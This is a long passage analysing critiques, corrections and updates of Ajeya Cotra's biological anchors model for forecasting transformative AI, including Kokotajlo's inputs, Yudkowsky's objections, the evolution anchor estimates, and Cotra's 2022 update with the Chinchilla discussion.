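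Kokotajlo wanted everyone to base their timeline on Cotra's model, adding parts for what it leaves out and adjusting the result for anything still missing. He did not want people to average the model's date with dates from other methods, such as economic growth trends.

The main reason was that the model assumes very little. Kokotajlo gave the example of someone who thinks data, rather than compute, is holding AI back. That person can move most of the 2020 requirement to very high values and replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in data gathering. He admitted that the output would be less interesting, but said the model would still work. He also wanted to use it to forecast a different event from TAI, the point of no return, after which it is too late to change how AI turns out.

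A model that can be adjusted to fit nearly any opinion about AI can't count as evidence for one of them until somebody supplies the inputs. Users of Cotra's model also had no past arrivals of TAI to check their results against, whereas climate modellers can check their settings against more than a century of temperatures from weather stations.

### Yudkowsky's critique and Karnofsky's bound

Yudkowsky had rejected the method before the argument about Kokotajlo's settings began. In December 2021 he published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, an essay on Cotra's report and earlier forecasts of the same type. He argued that a brain and an AI system use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. He compared the method to forecasting AI by asking when computers will have 20 watts of power, which is roughly what the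 brain uses.

Yudkowsky also noted that people tend to predict advanced AI will arrive about thirty years after they make the forecast, and that Cotra's 2050 fit this pattern. He thought better anchor weights would not help. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he later summed up his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". If people insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, he would say her timelines were too long.

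Yudkowsky offered few numbers of his own. Astral Codex Ten cites his even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan on 2030, which Yudkowsky did not mean entirely seriously. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky therefore both expected TAI well before Cotra did, but they disagreed about whether her model was useful for forecasting it.

Readers of the essay also argued about whether a "2020 compute requirement" means anything. One pointed out that if 2020 algorithms stop improving at some scale, no realistic amount of computation would turn them into TAI. Others cited chess. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less computation than the winner. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold, which makes hardware look more important. But the old programs cannot reach the 2015 standard on any practical amount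 of hardware, and by that measure software matters more. The requirement is easiest to define if TAI needs only a larger version of existing methods, which Yudkowsky doubted.

Karnofsky answered Yudkowsky's essay about three weeks later, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He regarded the model as a tool for informing timelines, not something that could generate a complete forecast, and said Cotra had presented it that way too. He thought Yudkowsky's comparison with earlier forecasts did little to undermine the report.

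Karnofsky elsewhere treated the model as a bound, which is compatible with much of Yudkowsky's argument because a better method than brute-force training would only make TAI arrive sooner. But the bound depends on the assumption that brute force would eventually work, so the question about old algorithms applies to it too.

The same defence is much weaker for Kokotajlo. To get a bound, a reader should choose inputs that err toward a later date and claim only that TAI will probably not take longer. Kokotajlo chose the inputs he thought most likely and used the result as a central estimate. He also wanted everyone to derive their timelines from the model, while Karnofsky wanted it to be one influence on them.

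A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay conceded that people could use Cotra's framework to build their own models, but said that most would not and were only looking at the default median. Another commenter defended the design, saying that Cotra had deliberately made it broad enough to represent very different views of software progress, though users had to supply more of the view themselves. Both points are fair, so a reader who supplied nothing was left with the default median of 2050, regardless of what Karnofsky said about bounds.

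### The exchange of December 2025

The argument about fitting came up in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, where Yudkowsky had said that Open Philanthropy deserved more blame than Cotra for a bad forecast because it had sponsored and cited the work. A commenter asked Yudkowsky whether he saw any value in Kokotajlo's later arguments for short timelines, since Kokotajlo regarded them as building directly on Cotra's report. The commenter remembered a 2022 talk in which Kokotajlo argued for ten-year timelines and said he stood on Cotra's shoulders. Kokotajlo confirmed that he thought of his work that way.

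After Kokotajlo described his rerun, another participant asked why he did not just admit that the intuition came first, if "Biological Anchoring" could give 2030 or 2050 equally well. On this view, people start with a date and then look for parameters that produce it, which is poor methodology.

Kokotajlo didn't think that was the order of events. As he remembered it, playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to say what had caused what. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions and said he had never denied it. He saw models as a way to express and refine intuitions, and sometimes to change them, but intuitions still played a central role. He promised to say so more loudly in future releases.

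Another participant brought up the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy. Frank Drake's original inputs gave anywhere from a thousand to a hundred million. Even if the equation is sound, nobody can get the answer from it without knowing the factors. The participant thought the same of Cotra's model and considered it natural to keep its structure and correct the inputs.

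Other people in the thread defended the method as the least bad one available, and were asked whether even the best available argument might be too weak to rely on. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of things that are wrong. A funder that has to decide what to support this year can't stop at "I don't know", but it can avoid basing its plans on a single median.

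A separate disagreement was about whether the models Kokotajlo later worked on built on Cotra's. One participant thought they obviously did not, and found it weird that he said they did. The answer depends on what counts as building on a model. The 2023 dialogue described Kokotajlo and Cotra as using the same basic approach, and Kokotajlo helped to explain the framework of Davidson's successor model, which Cotra's report inspired. He kept the comparison between the compute TAI needs and the compute somebody can afford, but put less and less trust in the biological quantities, which gave the report its name and most of its numbers.

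*AI 2027* is weaker evidence of how much Kokotajlo's median owes to Cotra's spreadsheet. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another of the scenario's authors, says that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The scenario therefore reflects a date he already held, but does not show how he arrived at it.

### How to tell learning from fitting

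Many different sets of inputs produce a median of 2030, so the median alone cannot show whether the inputs or the date came first. Inputs recorded before the user saw the result would be better evidence, but they are hard to get because the spreadsheet recalculates the curve whenever somebody changes a cell. Marius Hobbhahn, who later published an edited copy of the notebook, said that the disagreements with Cotra's inputs came before the date. Kokotajlo remembers the model changing his mind, but he did not give his earlier date, so nobody can measure the change.

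It would also help to know that a model had moved people in a direction they did not expect. There is at least one such case, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who wrote that Cotra's work had lengthened their timeline because it showed that some biological arguments for early dates were weaker than they had seemed. But the commenter may have learned this from the report's arguments rather than from the spreadsheet.

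In 2020 Kokotajlo relied partly on a comparison with the brain. By 2023 he trusted that comparison less, yet his requirement was still well below Cotra's, so his conclusion may have rested on something else all along. But three years of new language models had also given him fresh evidence, and his doubts about long horizons did not depend on the size of the brain.

The objection is stronger for some inputs than for others. Users can check a forecast of chip prices or training budgets within a few years, whatever they believe about TAI. The compute requirement is much harder to check, and Kokotajlo said that changing it was enough to move the date to 2030. The suspicion of fitting is therefore strongest for the input on which he and Cotra disagree most. He himself called it the most subjective input in the model.

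Cotra tried to test the requirement against existing systems. She reasoned that the AI models of 2020 should be nowhere near the abilities of a fruit fly if the requirement were about ten orders of magnitude higher than her estimate, and as capable as primates or large birds if it were ten orders of magnitude lower. The comparison is the right kind of evidence, but it is too coarse to rule out with any confidence a requirement a million times lower than hers. In answer to a question from abergal, Cotra confirmed that the test assumes the model's own scaling behaviour.

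The arrival of TAI would not settle the matter either. If TAI arrives by 2036, that will favour Cotra's aggressive settings over her best guess by only 45 to 18, or 2.5 to 1. It would also do little to show whether a forecaster chose the inputs for good reasons or to match a hunch.

Soon after the report came out, a commenter, Ofer, suggested a more demanding test: apply the same methods as if writing in 1998, 2012 or 2015, using the leading AI systems of each year, and compare the results with those for 2020. The forecaster would have to choose inputs by rules that could be applied to any year, which leaves less room for choosing them to suit a date. If the later requirements were lower by about as much as algorithms had improved between those years, users would have some reason to trust the number for 2020. If the requirements varied erratically by many orders of magnitude, neither Cotra's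 requirement nor Kokotajlo's would deserve much confidence.

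## Corrections, an added anchor and rebuilt versions

When Cotra posted the files, she warned that the report might well contain errors. Shah and Kokotajlo kept the model's structure and changed its inputs. Other readers corrected the files, rebuilt parts of them in different software or recalculated a single anchor.

### The GPT-N anchor

Eleni, an intern at Open Philanthropy, posted a revised version that fixed minor numerical inconsistencies between the report and the model. It also added a seventh anchor, GPT-N, with the horizon length of GPT-3. Cotra's best-guess sheet is unchanged, with six anchors and a median of 2052.

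The new anchor assumes that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be transformative and would get useful feedback about once every subjective second. Cotra, who adopted an anchor of this kind in August 2022, explained that it concerns the amount of computation and does not rule out other kinds of training. Developers could still refine the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour, as long as that stage needed far less data than the original training.

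The short-horizon anchor sounds similar but assumes more computation. The geometric mean of its range of horizons is about 32 subjective seconds. (Cotra calls this the mean, but the ordinary average is about 145 seconds.) A reader who put all the weight on this anchor was therefore assuming a typical horizon about 32 times as long as GPT-3's.

Dividing the short-horizon median of 1e31 FLOP by 32 gives about 3e29 FLOP for GPT-N. With the best-guess prices and spending, and the short-horizon anchor's rate of algorithmic progress, somebody could afford that in about 2031, four years before they could afford the short-horizon median.

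The effect on the overall median date depends on which anchor loses weight to GPT-N. Under the bell-curve approximation used for Shah's weights, moving ten percentage points from the short-horizon anchor brings the median forward by only about four months. That anchor has an over 90% chance of being affordable by 2052, so a cheaper version of it adds little. The change has more effect on early dates, adding about two percentage points to the probability by 2036. Taking the ten points from the long-horizon anchor instead brings the median forward by more than three years.

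GPT-N also avoids the doubtful assumption in Cotra's formula that training compute is proportional to the horizon. Its horizon is one, so its estimate stays the same if compute scales with some other power of the horizon. Vaniver asked why the relationship should be linear and suggested allowing for several possible forms. Cotra agreed that this uncertainty was a big deal, and said it had implicitly led her to put more weight on the short-horizon anchor and on "none of these". She did expect a linear relationship in clean artificial cases. For instance, adding a blank screen after every frame of an Atari game should double the computation needed for training.

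### The requirement in Guesstimate

A commenter on Cotra's announcement rebuilt the calculation of the 2020 compute requirement in Guesstimate, an online spreadsheet whose cells can hold probability distributions as well as single numbers. The commenter said the rebuilt version did nothing the notebook couldn't, but found its graphical structure very helpful for understanding the model. Users can turn on arrows that show which quantities feed into which others, instead of tracing the connections through Python code.

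The rebuild covers only the requirement, so it can't produce a date. It also leaves out Cotra's cut for computation that companies could already afford. The notebook makes this cut after the main calculation. Without the cut, somebody could afford the lifetime anchor's median requirement in about 2025, two or three years earlier than with it.

Some readers wanted to see the distributions without the cut. John, a commenter who had seen Cotra present the work in February 2020, had found those graphs the most informative and remembered two distinct peaks in the combined curve, which the report did not include. Cotra explained that the lifetime anchor in the presentation had assumed about one human lifetime of computation, while the released model assumed about a thousand. The separate peak had shrunk to "a modest bump", which John could see by running the notebook's code.

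### Roodman's review and the case against averaging

David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy, built the other Guesstimate model. He had reviewed Cotra's work in April 2020, five months before she released the draft, but his review was not added to her folder of public reviews until September 2022. A forum post from that month, *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, quotes the review's main argument.

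Roodman objected to the way Cotra combined the anchors. She took a weighted average of their distributions, although on her preferred inputs the anchors contradict one another. Roodman thought this threw away information, because in principle they all measure the same thing. In Bayesian reasoning, several uncertain measurements of one quantity combine by multiplication: multiply the distributions at every point, then rescale the result so that the total probability is one. For two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the combined mean is

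μ = (μ₁/σ₁² + μ₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

so the more precise measurement counts for more.

Averaging the anchors' distributions and multiplying them can give very different answers. Suppose the short-horizon anchor is centred on 1e31 FLOP and the evolution anchor on 1e41, each with a standard deviation of 2.6 orders of magnitude. An equal average puts only about 5% of the probability within one order of magnitude of 1e36, the midpoint on a log scale. Multiplication makes 1e36 the most likely value and puts about 41% of the probability in the same range. Roodman acknowledged that it was weird for the answer to land in a "no-man's-land" where neither distribution puts much probability, but it is the least unlikely value if both measurements are of the same thing.

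Multiplying all six anchors together in this way would give a result centred on about 2e34 FLOP, with a standard deviation of just over one order of magnitude. With the medium-horizon anchor's algorithmic progress, that much computation would be affordable in about 2043. But the result is far too precise, because the short-, medium- and long-horizon anchors all use the same estimates of the brain's speed and the model's size, so they are not independent.

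Several readers of the post thought multiplication was wrong for a more basic reason, which is that Cotra's anchors are rival hypotheses about the first TAI anybody could build, and the short- and long-horizon anchors can't both describe it. One reader said that multiplying would make sense only if the anchors were different sources of information about what TAI requires. Another pointed out that Cotra could have divided the evolution anchor by her estimate of how much better human designers are than natural selection. That would have turned it into a full estimate of the requirement, but she left it as a soft upper bound.

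A third reader suggested sampling a date for each anchor and taking the earliest if meeting any one anchor would be enough for TAI, or the latest if TAI had to meet all of them. Cotra's weights already work roughly like the first option, because each weight is the probability that its anchor is the workable route that requires the least compute.

These objections are convincing against multiplying the anchors, but Roodman was not recommending doing so mechanically. He wanted forecasters to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the anchors, and this led him to a single model with two levels of training. At the lower level, training adjusts the parameters of one neural network, as learning shapes an animal while it matures. At the upper level, researchers try out different designs, as evolution does over many generations, and each complete lower-level run is one step in this process.

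Steve's guess of 10 to 100 lifetime-long training runs came from much the same analogy. He believed that OpenAI had trained the largest version of GPT-3 only once, after choosing its settings by extrapolating from smaller models. In a two-level model, the lifetime and evolution anchors become two ends of one scale. Cotra's estimate for a human lifetime is 1e24 FLOP before any adjustment, so the evolution anchor's 1e41 FLOP is enough for 1e17 lifetimes. The main question is then how many full-length runs it takes to find a good design.

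Roodman's review linked to a Guesstimate model, but a reader of the forum post reported that the link did not work. No one posted a replacement in the comments, so the review's numbers are harder to check than its written argument.

### Where the evolution anchor's 1e41 comes from

Aldred (2022) gathered the main responses to Cotra's report in *AI timelines by bio anchors*, a reading list that he later extended. Three of the nine works under "Others" are solely about the evolution anchor, even though it has only 10% of the weight in the best-guess sheet.

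Cotra calculated her total by multiplying a length of time by a rate of computation. Almost all animals have neurons, so she dated the first nervous systems to when animals split from other life with complex cells, about 600 million years ago. She rounded this period to 1e16 seconds, although it is closer to 2e16.

The rate of 1e25 FLOP per second is based on nematodes, tiny worms of which 1e20 to 1e22 are alive at any time. Seven billion people, at 1e15 FLOP per second each, perform 7e24, nearly as much. But the human population was far smaller for most of its history, while the number of very small animals has probably stayed about the same. Cotra therefore treated the average ancestor as a nematode.

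### The cost of a world to evolve in

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that Cotra had counted only the computation inside nervous systems, though he did not dispute the figures for the worms. Neurons respond to their surroundings, so rerunning evolution would also mean simulating an environment. A program that trains a neural network to play Go, for instance, has to keep track of the board as well as run the network.

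Sempere did not know how detailed the environment would have to be. He estimated that the video game Minecraft needs about 5e11 FLOP per second, while a planet like Earth with a complex atmosphere might be far beyond existing supercomputers. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* gives a range for the extra computation on Sempere's approach, from 5e27 FLOP (Minecraft running for 1e16 seconds) to at least 4e29 FLOP. Both figures are negligible next to the total of 1e41 FLOP. Sempere also mentioned a weather supercomputer capable of 6e16 FLOP per second. Using all of it for every simulated second would add 6e32 FLOP, still less than a hundred-millionth of the total. The objection matters only if simulating the environment takes at least about as much computation as simulating all the nervous systems in it.

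One commenter tried to work out how good the environment could be without changing Cotra's estimate much. The commenter allowed 4e24 FLOP per second, less than half of what the nervous systems use. Spread over the Earth's surface, this provides about 1e12 FLOP per second for each 10-metre by 10-metre square, roughly the power of a good graphics card. Sempere doubted that the world would divide so neatly, since creatures and objects move between squares. Giving every nematode its own graphics card would increase the computation by about seven orders of magnitude. But the commenter thought the worms mattered little, and that other shortcuts might cut six orders of magnitude.

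Cotra had considered the problem in the report. She assumed that running the model would use most of the computation, and thought this was clearly true for models that work only with text, images or other recorded data. For agents that play video games, she understood that the agent and the game used similar amounts of computation. If that were also true of evolution, the total would only double. But she was not confident about richer simulated worlds, and Sempere was not convinced that her argument covered the evolution anchor.

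Another commenter noted that the efficiency of simulations might improve more slowly than that of learning algorithms. The reply was that Cotra's spreadsheet already sets algorithmic progress separately for each anchor. Users can therefore enter a different rate, but that doesn't show that the existing one is right. The commenter imagined a model that predicts advanced AI in the year 2022 + *N*, with *N* set to 1,000. Arguing that *N* should be 10 is a real criticism of that model, even though any user can change *N*. Cotra based her rates of progress on research into learning algorithms, and there is little reason to expect the same rates for simulating environments.

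### A recalculation from energy

Ahuja and Schmidt did their work during a 2023 mentorship programme. They first tried to extend Sempere's objection but made little progress, so they collected the existing criticisms. They then estimated an upper bound from energy, using their own Google Sheet.

Ahuja and Schmidt started from an approach by Ege Erdil, who had converted the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun into computation at the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for a computing step. This gave 1e45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt considered it unrealistic for living things to compute so efficiently. Using the energy efficiency of the human brain instead lowered the upper bound to 6e40 FLOP, and using that of the whole body lowered it to 2e40 FLOP. They still considered these limits conservative, because they expected most living things to process information less efficiently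 than people do.

The upper bound is, oddly, two to five times lower than Cotra's central estimate, and it depends on more than the conversion rate. The Earth intercepts about 1.7e17 watts of sunlight, and on Cotra's figures a 20-watt brain performs 5e13 FLOP per joule. Multiplying these over 1e16 seconds gives nearly 1e47 FLOP, about a million times the published bounds. Getting down to 6e40 requires counting only a tiny share of the sunlight, such as the part that ends up feeding animals, or assuming a far lower computing speed for the brain. Either choice changes the result much more than the difference between 2e40 and 1e41. Ahuja and Schmidt advised scepticism about their results and called the conversion from FLOP to intelligence "abstract and weird".

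### How little the median moves

The table puts several proposed values into the evolution anchor and keeps its weight at 10%. It uses the same bell-curve approximation as before.

| Evolution anchor (FLOP) | Basis | Change in probability by 2052 | Change in median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2e40 | Efficiency of the human body | +0.5 points | 3 months earlier |
| 6e40 | Efficiency of the human brain | +0.1 points | 1 month earlier |
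| 1e41 | Cotra's estimate | – | – |
| 1e45 | Sunlight at the Landauer limit | −0.8 points | 5 months later |
| 1e60 | Simulation of every molecule on Earth | −0.8 points | 5 months later |

The last two rows are the same because the evolution anchor contributes less than one percentage point by 2052, and raising the requirement can't remove more than that. If the anchor's distribution were twice as wide, it would contribute more, but raising the requirement could still delay the median by only a little over a year.

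Changing the weight has a larger effect. Ahuja and Schmidt list Marius Hobbhahn's proposal to lower it from 10% to 3%, on the grounds that evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. If the other anchors share the seven points in proportion to their weights, the median moves nearly two years earlier.

The evolution anchor matters more for judging whether TAI is likely this century. The supply of compute reaches the anchor's median requirement in the late 2070s, just as FLOP per dollar reaches the spreadsheet's cap. After that, supply grows only with the economy, at 3% a year, and takes 78 years to increase tenfold. Lowering the requirement to 2e40 therefore brings that date forward by about five years, while raising it tenfold delays the date until the 2150s. Erdil argues that our evolutionary history may have been unusually lucky, which Ahuja and Schmidt say could raise the requirement by a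 factor of up to a million. An increase that large would cut the overall probability of TAI by 2100 by perhaps five percentage points.

Sempere was thinking of this use of the anchor. He was persuaded that repeating all of evolution's computation would probably produce human-level intelligence, and treated the total as an upper bound. The commenter who defended the estimate had not realised that some people relied on the anchor so heavily. Cotra's report also gives reasons why a designed version of evolution might need less computation. Natural populations were probably much larger than necessary, and an artificial environment could test for intelligence more directly than survival in the wild does.

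### Mistakes that are easy to make with the files

Readers who put central values into the printed formula can get a requirement about twenty times higher than the notebook's. An error of that size in the medium-horizon anchor would delay its date by about ten years. Shah used rounder figures for the amount of data and got an estimate ten times lower than the centre of Cotra's distributions. He attributed the gap to multiplying medians instead of whole distributions. Copying the notebook's distributions is safer than recalculating them by hand.

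People discussing Sempere's objection used "FLOP" for both a total and a speed. The 5e11 figure for Minecraft is a speed, so it has to be multiplied by 1e16 seconds before it can be compared with the 1e41 total for evolution. Two rates of progress are also easy to confuse. A reader of Cotra's 2022 update asked whether she still expected algorithmic efficiency to double every 2.5 years. In the best-guess sheet, 2.5 years is the doubling time for FLOP per dollar, not for algorithmic efficiency.

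A more serious error was the starting value for FLOP per dollar, which affected every anchor. Cotra acknowledged in August 2022 that it was nearly ten times too low.

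## Ajeya Cotra's update of August 2022

The price correction was part of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, which Cotra posted on LessWrong in early August 2022. She moved her median date for TAI ten years earlier, to about 2040, and more than doubled her probability of TAI by 2036.

| Chance of TAI | Cotra's date in 2020 | Cotra's date in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
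| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 35% | – | 2036 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

Cotra also expressed the change as a ratio of odds. Raising her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35% means that what she had seen and thought since 2020 was about three times as likely in a world where TAI arrives by then as in one where it doesn't. For 2050, the ratio is only 1.5.

Cotra did not release an updated spreadsheet with these figures. They are her overall judgments, which she called personal timelines and expected to be volatile. Hobbhahn likewise distinguishes the 2020 report from "Ajeya's personal updates". Hadshar describes the post as updating the model, but Cotra worked out a replacement value for only one spreadsheet input, the price of computation. For her other reasons for the update, readers can tell which input would change but have to guess its new value.

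### The tenfold price correction

Cotra's figure for 2020 was 1e17 FLOP per dollar. She gave three reasons why it was too low:

- Her reference chip was Nvidia's V100, which was about to become outdated. The A100 came out in late 2020 and did two to three times as much computation per dollar.
- She used the public rental price of a V100, about $1 an hour. Big companies pay two to three times less.
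- She assumed that training runs achieve about a third of a chip's theoretical speed. Developers later achieved about half, or 1.5 times as much.

The midpoints of the ranges give a correction of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4, while the low ends give 6 and the high ends 13.5. Using the midpoints raises the 2020 figure to 9.4e17 FLOP per dollar and the 2025 figure from 4e17 to 3.8e18, the value Hadshar lists for Cotra.

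Some of this was progress after the report rather than a mistake about 2020. Developers really were getting about a third of the theoretical speed when Cotra wrote the report, and the A100 came out almost immediately after she published it. She still treated the whole factor as a one-time increase in the starting value and kept the doubling time of 2.5 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* supports that rate, with measured doubling times of 2.46 years for GPUs in general and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning.

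A 9.4-fold increase is 3.2 doublings, which would take eight years if FLOP per dollar were the only thing improving. The correction moves most dates by less than that because spending and algorithms improve too. For the short-horizon anchor in the early 2030s, FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, spending doubles every 2 years and the compute requirement halves every 3 years. Together these trends amount to 1/2.5 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.23 doublings a year, so the correction moves the date by 3.2 / 1.23 = 2.6 years.

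The next table applies the correction to each anchor's median, using the same hard limits on spending and algorithms as the earlier calculation of when supply catches up.

| Anchor | Affordable at the original price | Affordable at the corrected price | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | late 2027 | start of 2025 | 2.7 |
| Short horizon | mid-2035 | late 2032 | 2.6 |
| Medium horizon | late 2043 | mid-2039 | 4.1 |
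| Long horizon | 2062 | 2055 | 7.3 |

The long-horizon anchor gains the most because by the 2050s little except the price is still improving, but it has only 15% of the weight. Under the bell-curve approximation used for Shah's weights, the whole model's probability in 2052 rises by about nine percentage points. Cotra's curve rises by slightly more than two points a year in the late 2040s, so the overall median moves about four years earlier, to around 2048.

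The correction alone therefore accounts for roughly two and a half to four years of the ten-year shift. It also raises the model's probability for 2030 from about 8% to 11%, still below Cotra's new overall figure of 15%.

Cotra listed seven reasons for shorter timelines roughly in order of importance, with the price correction last. If each of the other six shortened her timeline by at least two and a half years, the total would be more than seventeen years, but she moved by only ten. The total can exceed the actual change because the reasons overlap and her reasons for longer timelines offset some of it. Still, it is hard to see how she could have reached 2040 by entering all seven changes in the spreadsheet and reading off the result.

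### A lower bar for transformative AI

Cotra's most important reason for shortening her timelines was that AI might need fewer abilities to be transformative than she had thought. In 2020 she imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in machine learning research and engineering, because the resulting systems would soon learn to automate the rest of science.

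In her simplified example, human researchers need ten more years to build an AI scientist. If they suddenly get AI developers that speed up their field tenfold, they need only one more year. An AI developer should also be easier to build than an AI scientist, since it has to master one field instead of all of them.

In the report's forecasting model, this would reduce both the AI model's size and the effective horizon length. Training compute grows as the 1.8th power of size, so an AI model a third as large needs about seven times less compute to train, and one a tenth as large needs about 63 times less.

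Because of the lower threshold, the dates in the two columns are also for slightly different events. On the AXRP podcast in May 2021, Cotra had defined TAI by economic growth ten times faster than today's, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. The new threshold would be reached earlier, so part of the ten-year shift comes from the changed definition, though only a small part if automated AI research leads to rapid growth as quickly as she expected.

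Several readers doubted that it would. One argued that the example assumes researchers' labour is the main limit on progress, when even small experiments are often short of computation, and replacing the researchers would not make the computers faster. Another accepted that AI systems could find small improvements to network designs and training methods by brute-force search, but thought that automating science would require a new kind of learning algorithm, which is much harder to search for. If these readers are right, the step from an AI developer to an AI scientist could take much longer than a year.

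### Shorter horizons and GPT-N

Cotra had argued for long horizons because models would need to learn new skills efficiently, and since 2020 she had seen little evidence that developers could train this ability without much compute. Language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples, but people can also do this almost instantly. A bilingual person who sees two English sentences with French translations knows to translate the third. Picking up such patterns therefore doesn't show that a model can learn something that takes people a long time.

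Cotra was also unimpressed by EfficientZero, a system that learned to play video games from little experience. It took a couple of hours per game to learn things like how the paddle moves left and right, which she thought a person would grasp in 15 to 60 seconds. A reader objected that a person has already spent years watching things move and collide. Cotra would have seen better evidence in a model that trained on several games and then learned to play an unfamiliar one decently in a few hours.

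Cotra instead concluded that the first transformative models might not need efficient learning. Models that write code can stay close to their training data, and plenty of data is available to train them: public code, companies' private code, records of programmers' keystrokes and the output of smaller models. Most of the reasoning behind a program also appears in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind it.

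A user could enter this change by moving weight to the short-horizon anchor. Under the same approximation as before, moving ten percentage points from the medium-horizon anchor makes the median about one year earlier, and moving them from the long-horizon anchor makes it about three years earlier. Shah had already argued for shorter horizons in 2020.

Cotra's next reason was the GPT-N anchor, which had already appeared in Eleni's revised file. She had considered the idea before, but it seemed more important to her once the lower bar made short horizons more plausible. She gave it "significant weight" without saying how much.

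### Investment, scaling and benchmarks

The 2020 spreadsheet extrapolates prices, algorithmic progress and spending as separate trends. Cotra now wanted the rate of progress to depend on how much people invest in research. If AI products make money, companies will spend more on hardware and software research than past trends suggest, and AI systems that fall short of TAI may do some of the research. Davidson later built a model around these effects.

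Users of the 2020 spreadsheet can model faster research by shortening the halving times, but the algorithmic ceilings limit the effect. At the corrected price, even if algorithms reached their ceiling immediately, the medium-horizon date would move by only about two months, though the short-horizon date could move by up to two and a half years. Users who expect AI to greatly speed up algorithmic research would also need to raise the ceilings.

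Two of Cotra's reasons came from watching AI progress since 2020. One was that deep learning had kept improving with scale, though it might have stopped. The model already gave an 80% chance that scaling up 2020 techniques would work without an astronomical amount of computation, so she became only modestly more confident. Raising that chance to 85%, by taking the five percentage points equally from the evolution anchor and "none of these", would make the median about a year and a half earlier.

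AI had also improved on some benchmarks much faster than forecasters predicted. The spreadsheet has no cell for this, because the model compares AI with brains and predicts little about particular skills. Cotra illustrated the problem by asking how good at coding a mouse would be if people had bred mice for it over millennia. She was unsure how much the results should change her forecast. A reader noted that most of the surprise came from two of the four benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, and that researchers had made those gains by combining fairly simple techniques with massive computation. That fits the model's emphasis on compute, but it is weak evidence that automating the researchers would speed up progress.

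### Reasons for longer timelines

Cotra thought the reasons for longer timelines were much weaker overall. One was a market downturn that had hit technology companies especially hard and made a $1 billion training run by 2025 seem a little less likely. Another was that companies had been slow to turn language models into useful products. She had expected assistants that write emails or do simple shopping, and coding tools that people liked more than OpenAI's Codex. One reader thought companies were holding back because they feared a public relations disaster. The evidence about products went out of date less than four months later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

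She also rejected some claims that often accompany short timelines. She did not expect a sudden jump in ability when researchers stumble on a "deep core of intelligence", and thought AI would gradually automate more of a researcher's work. She gave only about a 15% chance that training TAI would cost less than $10 billion, and a similar chance that a company less than 2% as valuable as the biggest technology companies would train it.

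Readers discussed DeepMind's language model Chinchilla more than any other reason for longer timelines. DeepMind's researchers had trained more than 400 models of different sizes to find how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. They found that developers should increase both in equal proportion as compute grew. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and performed better than DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, using the same training compute but four times as much data.

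### Why a cheaper way to train lengthens the forecast

Chinchilla reduced the computation needed to reach any given level of performance, but it makes the model's date for transformative AI later. The model sets the size of a transformative network by comparison with the brain. Chinchilla raises the exponent in Cotra's data formula from 0.8 to 1, so training a network of that size takes more data and therefore more computation.

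nostalgebraist (2022), who blogs about language models, shared the result on the AI Alignment Forum as *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. In a comment, Jacob Hilton worked out the effect on Cotra's estimates. If a transformative model has 100,000 times as many parameters as existing models, it needs 100,000^0.2 = 10 times as much training compute as Cotra estimated. Hilton expected this to push timelines back by a few years, to the extent that a forecaster relies on the brain-based anchors.

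Cotra's central estimate of 3e14 parameters is only about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, so the same calculation gives a factor of 4.4. At the corrected price, that factor moves the medium-horizon date from mid-2039 to late 2041, which reverses about half of the shift from the price correction. The effect in the notebook should be smaller because, as nostalgebraist pointed out, Cotra had used a broad distribution for the exponent, with substantial probability on 1 or more.

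Kokotajlo replied to Hilton that the result should shorten timelines overall, because developers could now reach the same performance with less computation. He would represent this in the model by lowering the number of parameters TAI needs. Nostalgebraist agreed about actual timelines, unless data ran short, and attributed the conflict to the model's assumption that TAI must always wait for a "sufficiently expensive model", however good smaller ones become. Hilton thought the shortening effect was much smaller than Kokotajlo did, since forecasters should already have expected some progress of this kind.

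The disagreement is partly about whether evolution trained the brain efficiently. If it did, a brain-sized network is the right target, and the extra data adds to the computation needed for training. But an animal needs a longer childhood to learn from more data, which gives it more chances to die before reproducing, so evolution may have produced a larger brain with too little training. In that case, a smaller network trained on more data could match a person. However, people learn language from far fewer words than AI models do, so a scaling law for language models may not describe brains at all.

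Shah discussed the same problem two weeks before Cotra's update, in an issue of the Alignment Newsletter that the blog New Savanna (2022) excerpted. He thought it was unclear whether Chinchilla gave any reason to expect a smaller transformative model. If it didn't, longer timelines might be the correct response.

Readers who changed only the exponent would therefore treat an improvement in algorithms as a setback. One commenter under Cotra's post found it strange to trust the biological estimate so much that more efficient training could delay TAI. The objection is good and also applies to other improvements that let small models do the work of large ones. Users can account for such improvements in Cotra's model, but they have to enter them as algorithmic progress too.

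Another reader worried about the data supply. One estimate put the public text available for training at 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), while Cotra's median transformative model needed 22 trillion data points even before Chinchilla. Others expected researchers to get more out of each token now that data was the obvious bottleneck. Developers could also use audio and video, or train a larger model on less data at a higher cost.

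### The uneven yearly probabilities

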